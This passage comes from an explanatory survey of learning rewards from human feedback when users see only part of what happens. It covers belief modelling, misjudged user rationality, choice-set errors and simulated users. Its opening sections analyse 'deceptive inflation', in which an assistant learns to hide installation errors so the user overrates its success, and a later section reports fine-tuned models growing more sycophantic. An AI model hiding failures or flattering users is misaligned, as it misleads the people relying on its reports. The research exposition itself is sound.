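If half of all attempts succeed, a normal installation is worth (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 on average and one that hides errors is worth (11 − 5)/2 = 3, so the user would prefer the normal one. But under the inferred totals, hiding errors is worth (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, so an assistant trained on them will hide errors. The researchers call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant gains by making the user overestimate what it has achieved. With these rewards, it happens whenever the user thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below five-sixths, because they then rate the driver-only log above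 an admitted failure.

A very suspicious user causes a different problem. Suppose that only 10% of attempts succeed, so the best plan is to stop after the driver, for a total of 1. If the user is 90% sure that a driver-only log conceals a failure, they rate it at −4.4. A normal attempt at installing CUDA is worth −2.5 on average, which is still better than −4.4. The assistant learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. The researchers call this overjustification. Now suppose that each situation always produces the same observation, and that a plan is best under the inferred totals but not truly best. The researchers prove that, compared with a truly best plan that the inferred totals don't favour, this plan involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

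Ratings would be right on average if the user knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. Someone who knew that the assistant always tries to install CUDA with errors hidden would recognise a driver-only log as a failure and rate it at −5. The plan would then score its true value of 3. The researchers consider such knowledge and reasoning unrealistic. The assistant's behaviour also changes as it trains, so the user would have to keep updating their beliefs.

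### What a model of the user's beliefs restores

Suppose the learner's model correctly assumes that the user saw only the log and considered the two explanations equally likely. The learner then treats −2 as the average of two totals, but it can't determine either total from the average alone. The next table shows three possibilities, with the average value of each plan when half of all attempts succeed. For simplicity, the learner's model already includes the fact that CUDA is worth the same whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors.

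| Driver only | Hidden failure | Plan: stop after driver | Plan: install normally | Plan: install and hide errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| −2 | −2 | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | −11 | 7 | 3.5 | 0 |

All three rewards produce the same ratings, but each makes a different plan the best. The potential shaping in the section on Markov decision processes also left the reward ambiguous, but it never changed the best plan in the environment where the learner collected its data. *When Your AIs Deceive You* shows more generally that comparisons can't distinguish two rewards if the user's averages under them differ by the same constant for every observation.

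The same difficulty arises without the simplifying assumption when an installation succeeds, because the log is the same whether or not the assistant hid errors. The ratings therefore determine only an average of the rewards for the two kinds of success. A reward function that fits the ratings could assign an arbitrarily high value to success with hidden errors.

In another of the paper's examples, modelling the user's beliefs removes the ambiguity completely. The assistant installs Python and may then try to install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default, the log mentions NumPy only if the installation fails. The assistant can also ask for a detailed log, which the user finds annoying. Relative to having Python alone, installing NumPy is worth 5 with the default log and 4 with the detailed one, and a failed installation is worth −1 with either. If half of all attempts succeed,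 the default log is better, with an average value of 2 compared with 1.5 for the detailed log.

Suppose, however, that the user sees a log that mentions only Python and thinks there is only a 10% chance that NumPy is installed too. They then credit a silent success with 0.5 instead of 5. A learner that doesn't account for the user's limited view values the default installation at (0.5 − 1)/2 = −0.25, so it prefers the detailed log.

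A learner that knows about the 10% can recover the true value. It first works out what Python alone is worth by comparing unambiguous logs in which NumPy fails to install with and without Python. The only unknown in the ambiguous log is then the value v of a silent success, and 0.1v = 0.5 gives v = 5. This works because rewards add up over steps, so Python is worth the same in every log. The same method fails in the CUDA example because an empty log is also ambiguous. The assistant may have done nothing, or it may have tried to install CUDA without the driver and hidden the error.

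The researchers tested four settings of these examples with a simulated user. The usual method, which assumes that the user sees everything, led to the wrong plan in all four. Modelling the user's beliefs led to the right plan in three, but in the CUDA setting in the tables above, the assistant still hid errors. According to the theory, the ratings in the other CUDA setting leave the reward ambiguous, and the researchers attributed the success there to luck.

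A learner can correct more easily for what the user sees imperfectly than for what the user doesn't see at all. In another of their examples, two actions are worth −1 and 2 and are equally likely beforehand, and the user identifies the action correctly two-thirds of the time. An action that looks like the worse one has an expected value of 0, and one that looks like the better one has an expected value of 1. The user's choices between these impressions therefore suggest a difference of 1, although the actions really differ by 3. A learner that knows the error rate can recover the true difference, even if it doesn't know what the user saw each time.

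If the reward remains ambiguous, modelling the user's beliefs can make the outcome worse. Suppose actions a and b look identical and are both worth 1, while c looks different and is worth 2. A learner that assumes the user sees everything gets all three values right. A learner that models the user as unable to tell a from b, and as considering them equally likely, must also allow for a reward of 5 for a and −3 for b, because these values also average 1. If it settles on that reward, it will choose a instead of c. A prior that favours moderate rewards would make this less likely, but that prior comes from the learner's designer rather than the ratings.

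The learner also needs to know the user's beliefs fairly precisely. In the NumPy example, if it assumes 12% instead of 10%, it infers a value of about 4.2 for a silent success and still picks the default installation. If it assumes 15%, it infers 3.3 and switches to the detailed log. The researchers prove that when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred totals. But as the example shows, the errors can need to be very small if the user thinks the true explanation is unlikely.

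Beliefs also differ from person to person, and nobody forms beliefs about the complete state of a computer. The researchers suggest modelling only what people believe about the features that affect the reward. They also mention mixing in some expensive ratings from people who have seen everything, or letting users question the assistant about what it did.

### When the learner's model of the environment is inexact

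In the software examples, the learner could see everything that the user couldn't. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that can't see the underlying state either. It estimates the probability of each hidden state at every step from a record of actions and observations, using a model, learned from other data, of how states change and what observations they produce. The user compares stretches of behaviour by logit choice, based on the expected rewards under the correct probabilities, which the learner's estimates may not match.

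Suppose a robot's sensor correctly reports whether a floor is clean 90% of the time, but the learner's model puts the figure at 70%. If clean and dirty floors are equally common, the user is 90% sure the floor is clean after a "clean" report and 10% sure after a "dirty" one. The learner thinks these figures are 70% and 30%. It therefore attributes the strength of the user's preference for "clean" reports to a difference in probability half as large as the real one, and concludes that a clean floor is worth twice as much to the user as it is. If the learner has the right value for the robot's time, it will make the robot clean for too long, and further comparisons will only make it more confident in the wrong value for a clean floor.

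For linear rewards, Zolnouri and Cayci prove a three-part bound on the error in the inferred reward. The first part comes from sampling and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The other two come from the inexact model and from a correction that keeps the estimate stable when some features hardly vary. With the setting they recommend, these two parts are roughly proportional to the square root of the average error in the learner's probabilities, and extra comparisons don't reduce them.

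Errors in the probabilities could also build up, since every update uses the inexact model again. Zolnouri and Cayci show that they level off, on average, if

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the same action is taken from the two least similar current states, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. κ_Φ measures the same thing for observations. If κ_P is 0.8 and κ_Φ is 0.5, α is 0.5, and the expected error never exceeds twice Zolnouri and Cayci's bound on the error from a single update. If two states always lead to different next states, as often happens in a deterministic environment, κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1, so the guarantee wouldn't cover many software tasks. The errors might still stay small there, and Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition can be stricter than necessary when outcomes are nearly certain.

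In simulations with 20 hidden states, the error in the learner's probabilities rose at first and then levelled off. In a separate simulation, the error in the inferred reward fell as the number of comparisons rose from 10 to 50,000, and it was generally larger when the probabilities were less accurate. This simulation added errors directly to the features instead of running a learned model, so it tests only the last step, from inaccurate probabilities to an inaccurate reward.

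### Known odds that vary

The learner can infer so much from the doctor's decisions because it has each patient's odds of a heart attack, and those odds vary. If every patient had a 30% chance of a heart attack, a thousand decisions to treat would show only that c is at most 0.3. The software user's ratings are limited in the same way. The user always has the same beliefs about a driver-only log, so their ratings provide one equation for two unknown totals.

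Varying the user's beliefs would provide a second equation. Suppose the experimenters collect some driver-only logs of which 20% conceal a failure, and tell the user so. If the user believes them, the rating of these logs will be −0.2 instead of −2. Writing x for the value of the driver alone and y for that of a hidden failure, the learner now has

0.5x + 0.5y = −2 and 0.8x + 0.2y = −0.2.

The solution is x = 1 and y = −5, which are the true totals. The user still can't see what happened in any single case.

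In both problems the learner needs the user's probabilities, but the doctor's are easier to obtain. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor judges the odds correctly from the evidence they use, so the learner can estimate those odds from hospital records of which patients turned out to have heart attacks. The software user's probabilities may be wrong and depend on how much that user trusts the assistant, so the learner can't infer how often the user suspects a hidden error from records of how often the assistant hid one in past installations.

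If the doctor misjudges risk, the learner may not notice. A doctor with c = 0.1 who mistakes every 5% risk for a 10% risk will treat patients from 5% upwards. These decisions fit a threshold of 0.05 perfectly, so the learner overestimates how much the doctor cares about missed heart attacks. The contradiction between patients A and B appeared only because the doctor and the learner ranked the patients differently.

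The software user's ratings fit the wrong totals just as well, so a learner that assumes the user sees the whole situation can't detect its error from them either. The consequences are worse if those totals are then used to train the assistant, because training shifts its behaviour towards the outcomes that the user overrates. A wrong estimate of the doctor's threshold, by contrast, doesn't change which patients arrive at the hospital.

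## When the model of the user's errors or options is wrong

The learner drew the wrong conclusion from the software user's ratings because it had a wrong model of what the user could see. A learner's model can also be wrong about how careful the user is or what else the user could have done. In a simulation, researchers can introduce such an error deliberately and measure how much harm it does.

### Too much faith in the user

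Ghosal and colleagues tested wrong values of β in a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours. The user gains or loses a fixed amount on each tile depending on its colour, so the reward is a vector of four numbers. The episode ends at a goal in the bottom-right corner. They scaled every reward vector to length 1 and gave the learner 1,000 candidates.

The simulated user gives demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, and emergency stops, in which they see a robot's planned path and choose where it should halt. They make logit errors in all three.

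The learner gets five pieces of feedback of one kind, averages the candidate rewards over its posterior and plans the best behaviour for that average. Regret is scaled so that 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than moving at random. The researchers compared a default learner, which assumes that β is 1, with one that is given the true β and one that estimates β from the calibration phase mentioned in the introduction. In that phase, the user gives five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards.

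When the user was much less careful than the default learner assumed, that learner had far higher regret than the other two. The learner that estimated β did almost as well as the one given its true value. When the user was more careful than assumed, all three did about equally well. The default learner's weights were less accurate, but they still led to good behaviour.

A small example shows why the harm is so one-sided. Suppose one option is better than another by 2 and the user's β is 0.5, so the user picks the worse option 27% of the time. If the learner knows β, one such mistake makes the true reward 2.7 times less probable relative to a reward that favors the worse option by 2. If the learner assumes a β of 5, the same mistake makes it 22,000 times less probable, and five pieces of feedback can't repair that. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a mistake, the likelihood of the true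 reward shrinks at least exponentially as the assumed β grows. The Bayesian Assistant is the extreme case because it can rule out the true user after a single mistake.

Underestimating β does not cause this problem. If the user never errs, the true reward remains one of the best explanations under any assumed β, and a low value only makes the learner slower to rule out other rewards. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing low when there is no good estimate.

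### Errors that are not logit

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated users with systematic biases. Some discounted the future too heavily, some cared mostly about the best moment of a path instead of its total, and others overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The learner still assumed logit errors, so no value of β described these users exactly.

Fitting β to demonstrations still helped with the first two biases. For a user with both, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the correct model of the biases. A short-sighted user's actions look careless under a model that assumes the user plans ahead, and a lower β keeps the learner from inferring too much from them.

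It didn't help with optimism, because a logit model fits a strong optimist's behaviour about equally badly under every candidate reward, so the learner has no good reason to prefer the true one. The same thing happened with extremely short-sighted users, even though a logit model could predict their behaviour well. A good fit to behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the reward.

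### Several kinds of feedback

A learner that can choose what kind of feedback to request uses β twice, first to decide which kind would be most informative and then to interpret the response. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons only when the user was careful. A careful user's demonstration reveals a lot because the user picks from every possible path. A careless user often demonstrates a path that reveals little about the reward, whereas the learner can build a comparison from two paths that differ in an informative way. At low values of β, comparisons were more informative even when the user was equally careful with both.

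In one test, the user's β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons, but the learner assumed 1 for all three. Most of the damage came from requesting the wrong kind of feedback. In another test, the learner assumed a β of 10 when the true values were between 0.1 and 1, and the damage came more from giving the answers too much weight.

The researchers also tried the method on seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards shown on the screen. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction unless the person pressed a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

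The researchers fitted β to each person's feedback on four rewards and tested the learner on the fifth. Fitting β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the learner chose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the 35 tests came from only seven people.

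### Why unlimited data would be more forgiving

These results are compatible with the theorem that a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward, which leaves the best behaviour the same. The theorem assumes unlimited data, and five pieces of feedback are too few for mistakes to average out. It also assumes logit errors, which the optimist doesn't make.

The learner must also be free to change the scale of the weights, so that it can make up for a wrong β by shrinking or stretching them. Ghosal and colleagues removed this freedom by fixing the length of every candidate reward at 1. The introduction's noisy user, who picks flight A over B 70% of the time and C over D 90% of the time, illustrates the possible effect. Scaled to length 1, that user's weights are (0.80, 0.60) and β is 4.8. Suppose the learner has unlimited choices, split equally between the two pairs, and the length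 stays fixed at 1. If it assumes a β of 10, the weights that best fit the choices are (0.71, 0.71). If it assumes 2.4, they are (0.94, 0.35). The low value gives the larger error here, so guessing low is good advice for small samples but not a general rule.

The theorem also fails when the learner combines different kinds of feedback. Suppose a user gives two features equal weights of 1, and the learner can infer one weight only from comparisons with a β of 10 and the other only from demonstrations with a β of 0.1. A learner that assumes a β of 1 for both will infer weights of 10 and 0.1. It will conclude that the first feature matters a hundred times as much as the second, and more data will only make it more confident. The learner needs the correct ratio between the two values of β, since multiplying both by the same number changes only the scale of the inferred weights.

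### Options the user did not have

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies a different mistake, in which the robot is wrong about which options the person considered. In its opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because the flashy packaging catches their eye, without noticing the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

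The experiments used four grids of 20 by 20 squares, with lava on some squares and a goal in the lower-right corner. The reward has a fixed weight of 2 on reaching the goal and unknown weights on lava and on each step. The user always demonstrates the best path from a list of options. The learner applies the logit formula to its own list, which may differ from the user's. If the demonstrated path isn't on the learner's list, the learner can detect the mismatch and stop, so the experiments covered only cases in which the path is on both lists.

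The mistakes fall into five classes, based on how the lists differ and whether the user could have shown the best path on either list. For each class, 24 random pairs of lists were drawn. Regret is measured relative to a learner with the right list, so a negative number means the mistake happened to help.

| Class | The learner's mistake | Could the user show the best path? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
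| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the user lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | 0.00 |
| B2 | Adds options the user lacked | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.06 |

There is no B1, because a learner that only leaves options out can't list a path the user lacked. The median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes didn't change what the learner did. The average for B3 was high because of a few very bad outcomes, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

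The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly. In both classes, the user has the best path available and demonstrates it, so swapping the two lists doesn't change the demonstration. The swap turns an A1 case into an A2 case, and the learner gains in one whatever it lost in the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if both orders are equally likely, although a single mistake can still do harm.

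### A reversed preference

The disasters in B3 happen when the path the user shows is the worst one on the learner's list. In an invented example, a user dislikes both lava and long walks, with weights of −1 per unit of lava and −0.5 per step. They can show only two paths, both bad. Both take 30 steps, but path W has 8 units of lava and path X has 10, so they show W.

The learner's model leaves out X. In that model, the user could have shown path Y (7 units of lava, 20 steps) or path Z (4 units, 24 steps). W, which the user apparently chose, has more lava and more steps than either. The table shows the learner's posterior probabilities, starting from four equally likely candidates and using a β of 1.

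| Weights on lava and steps | Correct list (W, X) | All four paths (B2) | W, Y and Z (B3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −0.5), the truth | 44% | under 1% | under 1% |
| (−1, 0.5) | 44% | 66% | 21% |
| (1, −0.5) | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| (1, 0.5) | 6% | 30% | 78% |

With the correct list, the learner infers that the user probably dislikes lava, but it learns nothing about steps because both paths take 30. In the last column, the most probable reward is the exact opposite of the true one. Adding X to the learner's list helps, even though the list is still incorrect. X has even more lava than W, so a user who loved lava would have shown X. The learner now gets the sign of the lava weight right but still gets the sign of the step weight wrong. Freedman and colleagues give an example with the same pattern.

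They suggest giving the learner a long list when in doubt, because this makes B3 less likely. But a long list wouldn't have helped the robot in the peanut example, whose mistake was to include a packet the shopper never noticed. A long list also failed in a fifth grid, where the simulated user took "goal" to mean that every path had to end there. The user therefore never considered a path that avoided the lava but didn't reach the goal. The learner assumed the user had considered and rejected that path, and its regret was 0.67. The randomly drawn lists show which kinds of mistake can be serious, but not how often people's real oversights fall into each class.

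### Can behaviour alone reveal the errors?

Every learner described so far assumes some model of how users err. A learner could instead try to infer the user's errors and preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour can't determine both, even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

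A person can be described as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner therefore contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

A traveller who always books the cheapest flight may like low prices and choose perfectly. They may also like high prices and have a planner that always picks the worst option. Or they may book the cheapest flight out of a habit unrelated to what they want, in which case R can be anything. In general, every reward fits every policy π, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. Watching the user under a second discount factor could remove the similar ambiguity left by potential shaping in the section on Markov decision processes, but it can't remove this one, because all these pairs of planner and reward predict the same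 behaviour in every situation. Without further assumptions, the assistant has no safe choice either, since whatever it does, some reward that fits the user's behaviour makes its regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations, and a planner that always picks the worst option seems needlessly strange. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. They argue as follows:

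1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute the policy by applying p to R. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. "Ignore the reward and follow π" takes only a few more instructions than π. So does a pair in which the person chooses perfectly and gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do. These absurd pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. A realistic pair has to record which of the person's choices are mistakes and how bad they are, which takes extra information. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine.

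A separate argument concerns the opposite reward, −R. From a realistic pair (p, R), one can build a planner −p that treats every reward as its negative. The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same behaviour as (p, R) and adds only two minus signs.

The first two steps are proven, assuming a reasonable programming language. The third is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, and that centuries of work haven't produced a simple theory of mistakes.

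### Replies to the argument

The conjecture is open to dispute. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might well work by representing what they want and planning for it, since that is roughly how people explain each other. A realistic pair would then be about as simple as the policy, and the absurd pairs would have little or no advantage. Small differences in length also matter more than "close to the simplest" suggests, because under the standard simplicity prior each extra bit of program halves the probability. Ten extra bits make a pair about a thousand times less likely. But this favours the realistic pair only if it is the shorter one, and nobody can calculate the lengths. Even if it is shorter, it's unclear how many bits two minus signs would add.

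Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the absurd pairs also do well if long running times count against a program, as long as the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out a reward of zero, but other absurd pairs could divide the complexity more evenly.

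A more practical reply is to accept the argument and add an assumption. For example, if we assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the planner that always picks the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann also favor adding assumptions, which they call normative because the assumptions are partly about what counts as rational. They think people must share many of these assumptions to agree about each other's motives as often as they do. An editor's note to Armstrong's forum version, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, makes the same point about machine learning, that a program can't learn the biases and the reward together "without more assumptions".

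In a calibration phase, Ghosal and colleagues tell people which reward to pursue so that they can observe people's errors directly. This method assumes that people really pursue that reward and that they make similar errors when pursuing their own. Neither assumption can be proved from behaviour, but both are much weaker than assuming that people are logit choosers with a β of 1.

Knowing how a person reaches a decision might also help reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may be trying to flatter him by letting him win, and the call alone doesn't show which. If she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above 50%, she wants the money. If she judges them from Bob's confident manner and calls when they are below 50%, she wants him to win. To tell these apart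 in a real player, a researcher would first have to know which brain activity represents the chance of winning.

### When irrational users reveal more

Users' systematic errors don't always make their reward harder to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated users who plan in various mistaken ways and gave the learner an exact model of how each one plans. They used 20 random decision processes, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. They scored the learner by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward.

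With 30 observed steps, seven of the eight kinds of error tested had at least one setting at which the learner did better than with a perfect user. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses. The learner did best with strong optimism, logit noise with a β of 10, and a belief that outcomes are more random than they are. Most kinds of error also had settings that made inference worse.

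Logit noise helps because error rates show how close a decision was, as the introduction explains. Some of these users make no random errors, but they still help the learner because their behaviour depends more on their reward than a perfect user's does. In a 5-by-5 grid of ice, holes and two prizes, a perfect user always took a detour round a hole to reach a prize worth 4, whether the closer prize was worth 1 or nothing. A user who could plan only five steps ahead went for the closer prize if it was worth anything. A learner that knew about the five-step limit could therefore tell the two rewards apart, which it could never do by watching the perfect user.

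A driving simulation shows the size of the effect, using four possible rewards that differed in how much the driver cared about keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into the next lane in much the same way under all four rewards, so the learner gained only 0.004 nats of information out of a possible 1.39 (ln 4). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead tried to overtake by leaving the road if they cared a lot about speed. From the three-step drivers, the learner gained 0.70 nats, about half the maximum.

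The benefit disappears if the learner's model of the user is wrong. When the learner treated all the biased users as logit choosers with a β of 10, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For instance, when a short-sighted user takes the closer prize, such a learner infers that the user values it almost as much as the distant one. The high β may explain part of the problem, since Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β made short-sighted users much less misleading.

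Chan and colleagues also found that an approximate model of the user's errors often beats the logit assumption. Knowing the kind of error usually helped, even without knowing its exact strength. A learner that modelled short-sightedness as heavy discounting did better than the logit learner even when the user had a fixed planning limit, as did a learner that assumed a fixed planning limit when the user discounted heavily. These results are encouraging for the search for better models, but the researchers specified the kind of error in the simulations. With real people, the learner would need another way to identify it.

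### Learning how people err

Recent work tries to replace the single fixed β with something closer to how people behave. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that the person's answer reflects a known bias, and the learner uses

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D))),

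where t is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. Suspicious answers then count for little.

One experiment used simulated answers to questions about 29 kinds of bias, with three biased answers for every correct one. Language models trained with any fixed β gave the correct answer about 2% of the time, compared with 42% before training. With a separate β for each answer, they were correct 68% of the time. No fixed β could have worked, because it makes all answers count equally and most of them are biased. A little calculus shows that, at this three-to-one ratio, the learner will prefer the correct answer only if its β is more than three times that of the biased ones.

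The gain in accuracy then depends on how well the judge recognises the bias. For the 21 biases that it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the judge supplies the normative assumptions, and the researchers also corrected it with 20 labelled examples of each bias. Relying on such assumptions is reasonable for errors about probability, which have a right answer, but Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling what people say they prefer can be paternalistic.

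In *Asking Smarter Questions*, β differs by feature as well as by question. If a person ignored the robot's speed when comparing two movements, the learner can set β to zero for speed on that question. It then infers nothing about speed from the answer, whereas an ordinary learner would take the answer as a sign that the person is indifferent to speed. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) addresses the related problem of inferring from people's behaviour what they fail to attend to.

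Ordinary comparisons can't separate β from the weights. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) makes this possible by adding payments to some of the options. Suppose one unit of reward is worth a dollar to the user. If adding a dollar to an option raises the log-odds of choosing it by 0.5, then β is 0.5, and dividing the earlier estimates by 0.5 gives the weights in dollars. The method assumes that people consider small payments as carefully as everything else in the comparison.

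Errors can also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a user who is still finding out what they like. The user makes logit choices based on their current estimate of the reward, and their total estimation error over T choices grows more slowly than T. If it grows like the square root of T, for example, the average error after 10,000 choices is a tenth of what it was after 100. A learner that treated all the choices alike would infer wrong preferences from those the user made before knowing what they liked.

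Another approach infers how far ahead people plan. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses new recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and existing data from 47 people in a driving game. Its method infers one reward for everyone in a task but lets the planning distance vary with the situation. It predicted 65% of actions in new road crossings, compared with 55% for a standard method that assumes long-range planning. In the driving game, it predicted 72%, compared with 63%. The two methods inferred consistent rewards, so the improvement came mainly from a better account of how people plan. Better predictions also cannot prove that either reward is right, since Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs of planner and reward predict behaviour perfectly.

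A learner could test the user instead of only watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options that either succeed or fail, and learns from the results. Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, but the user overlooks half of all successes. This user will behave exactly like an attentive user whose options succeed 40% and 20% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices and doesn't know the success rates can never tell the two users apart.

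Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. Someone who is confident that an option is good explains away its failures. Biechy and colleagues prove that if this tendency is strong enough, an observer can expose it by making the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user eventually gives up on the option, while a biased one keeps choosing it. They calculate how many failures would be enough and assign a penalty to each, since the observer is deliberately worsening the user's results. The test would not expose the user who overlooks half of all successes, because that user notices failures as well as anyone else.

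## Simulated users compared with people

Most of the results so far come from simulated users, but the flight task and *From Weights to Words* also tested people. In the flight task, the best assistants predicted people's choices less accurately than those of simulated users. In *From Weights to Words*, corrections helped less with people than with simulated users.

When a simulated user follows a formula, its true reward is known exactly. In a growing number of experiments, a language model plays the user instead, based on a written description of a person. Such a user can chat or edit a text, which a formula can't do, but the description doesn't fully specify a reward. For example, a prompt might describe someone who likes short flights and watches their spending, without stating how much they would pay to save an hour. The model may then act as if an hour is worth different amounts in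 different conversations. If a learner infers $60 an hour, there is no true figure to compare it with.

### The same experiment with people and with GPT-4o

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran the same experiment with people and with simulated counterparts. They began with PRISM, a 2023 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described themselves and their values, wrote a few sentences about how they wanted AI to behave, and rated replies from language models. Two years later, 530 of them returned to compare four versions of Llama, Meta's open language model. The ordinary version had no extra training, and neither did the prompted version, which received a description of the person. The researchers fine-tuned the pooled version on everyone's ratings together. They trained the individual version similarly, but it also learned a short numerical code for each person from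 that person's ratings.

Each participant discussed four themes, such as their values or emotional wellbeing. They talked to all four models side by side, without knowing which was which, and then ranked them.

In the simulation, OpenAI's GPT-4o played each participant, using their demographic details and what they had written about themselves. In Sim-Judgement, one of the two main conditions, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, Sim-Dynamic, it received only the instructions for the theme, held its own conversations with the four models and then ranked them. Sim-Judgement is easier because the simulated user can see what the participant wrote, but only Sim-Dynamic could replace the participant.

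Both simulations came close to people's overall ranking of the four versions. People liked the individual version best, followed by the pooled, ordinary and prompted versions. Sim-Dynamic produced the same order, and Sim-Judgement only swapped the top two. That is a small mistake, since people's own first choices showed no significant difference between those two. Kirk and colleagues also calculated a popularity score for each version from each set of rankings. The simulated scores had a correlation of 0.99 (Sim-Judgement) and 0.98 (Sim-Dynamic) with the human ones, although four versions are very few for a correlation.

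The individual judgements were much less accurate. The table compares each simulated ranking with the ranking of the person it was meant to imitate. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of models that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in the opposite order, divided by the six possible pairs.

| Source of the ranking | Average τ | Favourite model correct |
|---|---|---|
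| Guessing | 0 | 25% |
| Sim-Dynamic | 0.11 | 32% |
| Sim-Judgement | 0.22 | 40% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 69% |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.22 means that about 61% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.11 means about 56%. The last row shows how closely people's rankings matched their own ratings of each model from 0 to 100. They gave both in the same session, so their consistency over several weeks might be lower, and a simulator is unlikely to exceed that consistency.

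The published odds ratios imply that people ranked the individual version first about a third of the time, so a program that always named that version, without any information about the person, would have roughly matched Sim-Dynamic's 32%.

A simulation can be right on average and still predict individuals poorly. Suppose 60% of people prefer model X to model Y. A simulator that picks X 60% of the time, regardless of which person it is simulating, reproduces the overall result but agrees with individuals only 52% of the time on average (0.6² + 0.4²). This is good enough for choosing which model to release, but not for inferring one user's reward, because the simulator's choices don't depend on the user.

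### Why the individual judgements went wrong

Part of the problem was the order in which GPT-4o saw the models. The order was random, so the favourite should have appeared in each position 25% of the time. Among people, the figures ranged from 23% to 29%. GPT-4o preferred the first model 34% of the time and the last 15% in Sim-Judgement, and 45% and 7% in Sim-Dynamic. Because the order was randomised, this bias largely cancelled out in the four models' averages, but it still distorted many individual rankings. If the researchers had always listed their new method first, the simulation would have made it look far better than it was.

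The simulated users also talked differently from people. They favoured general topics such as work–life balance and universal basic income, while people also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. An automatic grader scored both groups' messages from 1 to 10. Simulated users averaged 2.3 for naturalness, compared with 7.3 for people, and 3.4 for flattery and excessive agreement, compared with 1.2 for people. The models talking to simulated users changed in response, for example by becoming more opinionated.

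When a person became more flattering, the model tended to become more flattering in its next reply, and when the model became more flattering, so did the person. But when a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less flattering. Fine-tuning had made the models more sycophantic, so a researcher who used simulated users to predict how that would affect conversations with people would get the wrong answer.

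GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues describe their way of prompting it as widely used but relatively naive. But a stronger model isn't necessarily a better simulated user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks, including booking and changing flights. On an index of similarity to human users, people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. The simulated customers tended to give all their information at the start and rarely complained about mistakes, which made the AI agents look more successful than they were with people.

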